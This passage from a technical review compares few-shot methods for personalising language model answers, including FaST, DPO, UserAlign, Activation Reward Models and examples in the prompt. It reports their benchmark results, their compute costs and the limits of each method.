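FaST with RFT had the best average and still performed well with only 16 questions. It can also learn a preference that none of the available options satisfies. For example, Grog, a reckless half-orc barbarian, had only fairly cautious actions to choose from, and the ones he chose suited him poorly. FaST still learned that he favours direct action, and the judge preferred its new actions to his original choices 70.7% of the time.

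DPO did surprisingly well for such a small dataset. Fifty ELIP questions give 150 triples, because each chosen answer is paired with three rejected ones. Ten passes in batches of 16 make about 94 updates, compared with two in Wedgwood and colleagues' test on 250 triples. This supports the suspicion that their DPO run was too short. But when the judge compared the methods' answers directly, DPO ranked above every version of FaST on ELIP and second to last on DnD.

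Each ELIP user's preferences fit in one sentence, but Thonet and colleagues didn't test the simple alternative of putting that sentence in the small model's prompt. When they gave GPT-4o a description of the user, its answers gained 0.84 on DnD and 0.80 on ELIP, though GPT-4o is also a much stronger model. A questionnaire is more useful for people who can't easily say what they like, but tests on simulated users with written profiles can't measure how well it works for them.

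Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also give each user a weighted mix of reward functions, but they use data from other users to learn starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user's few choices. This should work best when the new user resembles earlier ones.

### UserAlign: a few comparisons for one question

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that personalizes answers without training the language model. The model writes a pool of answers to the user's question, and the user compares a few pairs of them. UserAlign then returns the answer that seems to suit the user best.

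UserAlign describes each answer by a list of numbers, such as 64 numbers from a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. It assumes that a user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of these numbers and starts with no knowledge of the weights. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the weights that best fit the user's choices so far. The answer with the highest score under these weights is the favourite.
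2. Consider all the weights that the choices haven't ruled out, and find the answer that could beat the favourite by the largest margin. This is the challenger.
3. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance, ε, deliver the favourite. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two answers and rule out any weights that conflict with the choice.

Suppose the answers are dinner suggestions, described only by how spicy and how plant-based they are. If the user prefers a spicy beef curry to a mild one with the same amount of beef, UserAlign rules out every negative weight for spice, which is half of the possibilities. If the user then prefers a spicy lentil curry to the spicy beef one, UserAlign rules out half of the rest, so after two choices it can focus on spicy vegetarian dishes.

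Pădurean and colleagues prove a guarantee for a more cautious variant, which allows for inconsistent choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, it delivers an answer whose score is within ε of the best in the pool. They also prove an upper limit on the number of comparisons, which is proportional to

$$\Omega K^2 \log(\Omega K^2), \qquad \Omega = \frac{S^2 \kappa}{\max(\epsilon, \Delta)^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

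Here $K$ is the number of answers, $d$ the number of features, $S$ a limit on the size of the weights, $\Delta$ the smallest score gap between two answers, and $\kappa$ a factor that grows when some choices are very predictable. With 20 answers, 64 features, $S$ = 3, δ = 0.05, $\kappa$ = 2 and a generous ε of 1, the expression is about 6 million.

With these settings, the variant can't rule out any weights until the user has made about 450 comparisons. UserAlign is fast because it treats every choice as correct. The guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut, and a single mistaken click can rule out the user's true weights.

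It still worked with real people. Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to choose among 20 food suggestions or 40 pieces of concept art for a video game. Afterwards, participants compared the selected answer with the model's default one. These are the win rates for people who followed their own tastes:

| Selection method | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Art, 10 comparisons | Art, 20 comparisons |
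|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer, no comparisons | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

*Source: Pădurean and colleagues.*

Most of the gain comes from asking the user any questions at all. Choosing the pairs carefully added 6 to 9 points for food and 2 to 3 for art, with a standard error of about 5 points for each difference. Participants who played an assigned character benefited more, perhaps because a short description leads to more consistent choices. Familiarity may also have raised the win rates, since participants had often seen the selected answer several times before the final comparison.

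A knockout tournament would need 19 comparisons to find the best of 20 answers. UserAlign needs fewer, but its sessions still took 7.5 minutes on average. People might spend that long on a holiday plan or a logo, but not on everyday questions. The method uses a moderate amount of compute, since writing 20 answers of 1,000 tokens takes about 10 times as much as writing one, and there is no large reward model to run.

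UserAlign also starts over with every new question, which Pădurean and colleagues list as a limitation. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and Niu, 2026) uses a person's past comparisons to avoid asking for unnecessary new ones. Those comparisons may already settle which of two answers is better, even when the language model's prediction is uncertain. The method drops answers that the user would almost certainly reject, then has the user compare the two remaining answers on which the evidence conflicts most. Unlike UserAlign, it then trains the model with DPO.

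### Activation Reward Models

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering to turn an ordinary language model into a judge. The method changes the activations of the model that scores the answers, not the one that writes them.

The method uses attention heads, the units within each layer that pass information between tokens. The model reads labelled examples, each followed by a question such as whether the response meets the criterion. The method averages each head's output at the last token, then searches for a set of heads that helps the model judge correctly. The search takes 600 steps and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The score for a new answer is the model's probability of saying "Yes" when the stored averages replace the selected heads' outputs.

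The 2025 preprint reports results on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. The researchers used up to 130 examples for each category, such as safety or reasoning.

| Method | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | 0 | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with examples in the prompt | 8 | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with LoRA | 130 | 73.6% |
| Activation Reward Model | 12 | 76.1% |
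| Activation Reward Model | 40 | 76.0% |
| Activation Reward Model | 130 | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0 | 87.6% |

*Activation Reward Models here also use Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Source: 2025 preprint.*

Twelve examples gave most of the benefit, which is encouraging for personalisation. But the flat curve could also mean that the model mainly learns how to do the task from the examples, and learns little about what makes an answer good.

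Chai and colleagues also built a benchmark called PreferenceHack, in which wrong answers have features that judges tend to like. When the wrong answers were longer, Qwen chose correctly only 1.4% of the time and GPT-4o 3.9%. With 80 examples, the Activation Reward Model reached 78.4%. But the wrong answers in the examples were padded in the same way, so a model could do well by learning to prefer shorter answers. A test that also included long correct answers would show whether the model had learned to ignore length.

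The method would need little storage for each user, at most about 0.2 MB for a model of this size. But the experiments did not test personal preferences, because the criteria were the same for everyone. The preprint suggests that the method works best for well-defined criteria such as safety, where a few examples make the rule clear. A preference like "never use bullet points" is well defined in this way, but a taste for a certain sort of humour may not be.

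### Examples in the prompt

The simplest way to use a few choices is to put them in the prompt. This needs no training and works on models whose weights and activations the developer can't access.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared it with sparse-feature steering on Gemma-2-9B. They defined artificial users by how much each one values eight aspects of style, such as conciseness, friendliness and directness. They suppressed SAE features one at a time and measured how this changed the style of the model's answers, instead of building DSPA's usual map. For each user, they then suppressed either the five features whose suppression helped most or every feature whose suppression seemed to help. They tested the methods on 40 prompts.

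| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 2.400 |
| Steering, all helpful features | 2.431 |
| Steering, top five features | 2.539 |
| Written description of the user's preferences | 2.573 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 2.875 |
| Five examples and steering, top five features | 2.888 |
| Five examples and steering, all helpful features | 3.173 |

*Source: Wedgwood and colleagues.*

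Five examples clearly beat steering, and combining the two gave the highest score, 3.173. The paper's revised version reports the same figures. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other, but the gains are odd. Suppressing all the helpful features added only 0.03 on its own but 0.30 on top of the examples, while suppressing the top five added 0.14 on its own but only 0.01 on top of the examples. The highest score needs replication, because it comes from 40 prompts and has no margin of error. The scoring also favours steering, because it uses the same eight aspects of style that determined which features to suppress.

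In a second test, ten reward models scored the answers. Even one example in the prompt beat steering, and five did better still. Steering beat the written description this time. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't report a score for the combination.

For each question, the software picked the five most similar examples from a training set of 160 prompts. A new user who had given only five examples wouldn't have this advantage, because the software would have to use those five even if they had little to do with the question.

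Prompting had lower average gains than both FaST and DPO in Thonet and colleagues' experiments. Their model had only 3 billion parameters, and small models tend to make poorer use of examples. But the best prompting method won 74.8% of comparisons against the unpersonalised model, close to the 77.1% for FaST with RFT. A developer who wants to avoid training a model for every user may accept a gap of about two points.

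The main drawback of prompting is that the model has to read the examples with every query. Five examples, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, add 10,000 tokens. Reading them takes 20,000P FLOPs on top of the 4,000P for an ordinary query, so each query takes six times as much compute as usual. By the break-even formula, the extra compute equals that of the 50-choice DPO run after 800 queries. If each example has only 200 tokens in total, the extra compute per query is 50%, and the break-even point rises to 8,000 queries, or more than two years at ten a day.

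A developer can store the results of the model's first pass over the examples so that the model doesn't have to process them again. For Llama 3.1 8B, the stored results for 10,000 tokens take up about 1.3 GB, roughly 16 times as much as a LoRA adapter. Each new token also takes about a third more compute, because the model has to compare it with all the stored ones. If the software picks different examples for each question, it can reuse much less of the stored results.

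*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends using both prompts for the immediate context and trained adapters for long-term preferences. A developer could start with examples in the prompt and train adapters only for frequent users, who by then would probably have made more choices to train on.
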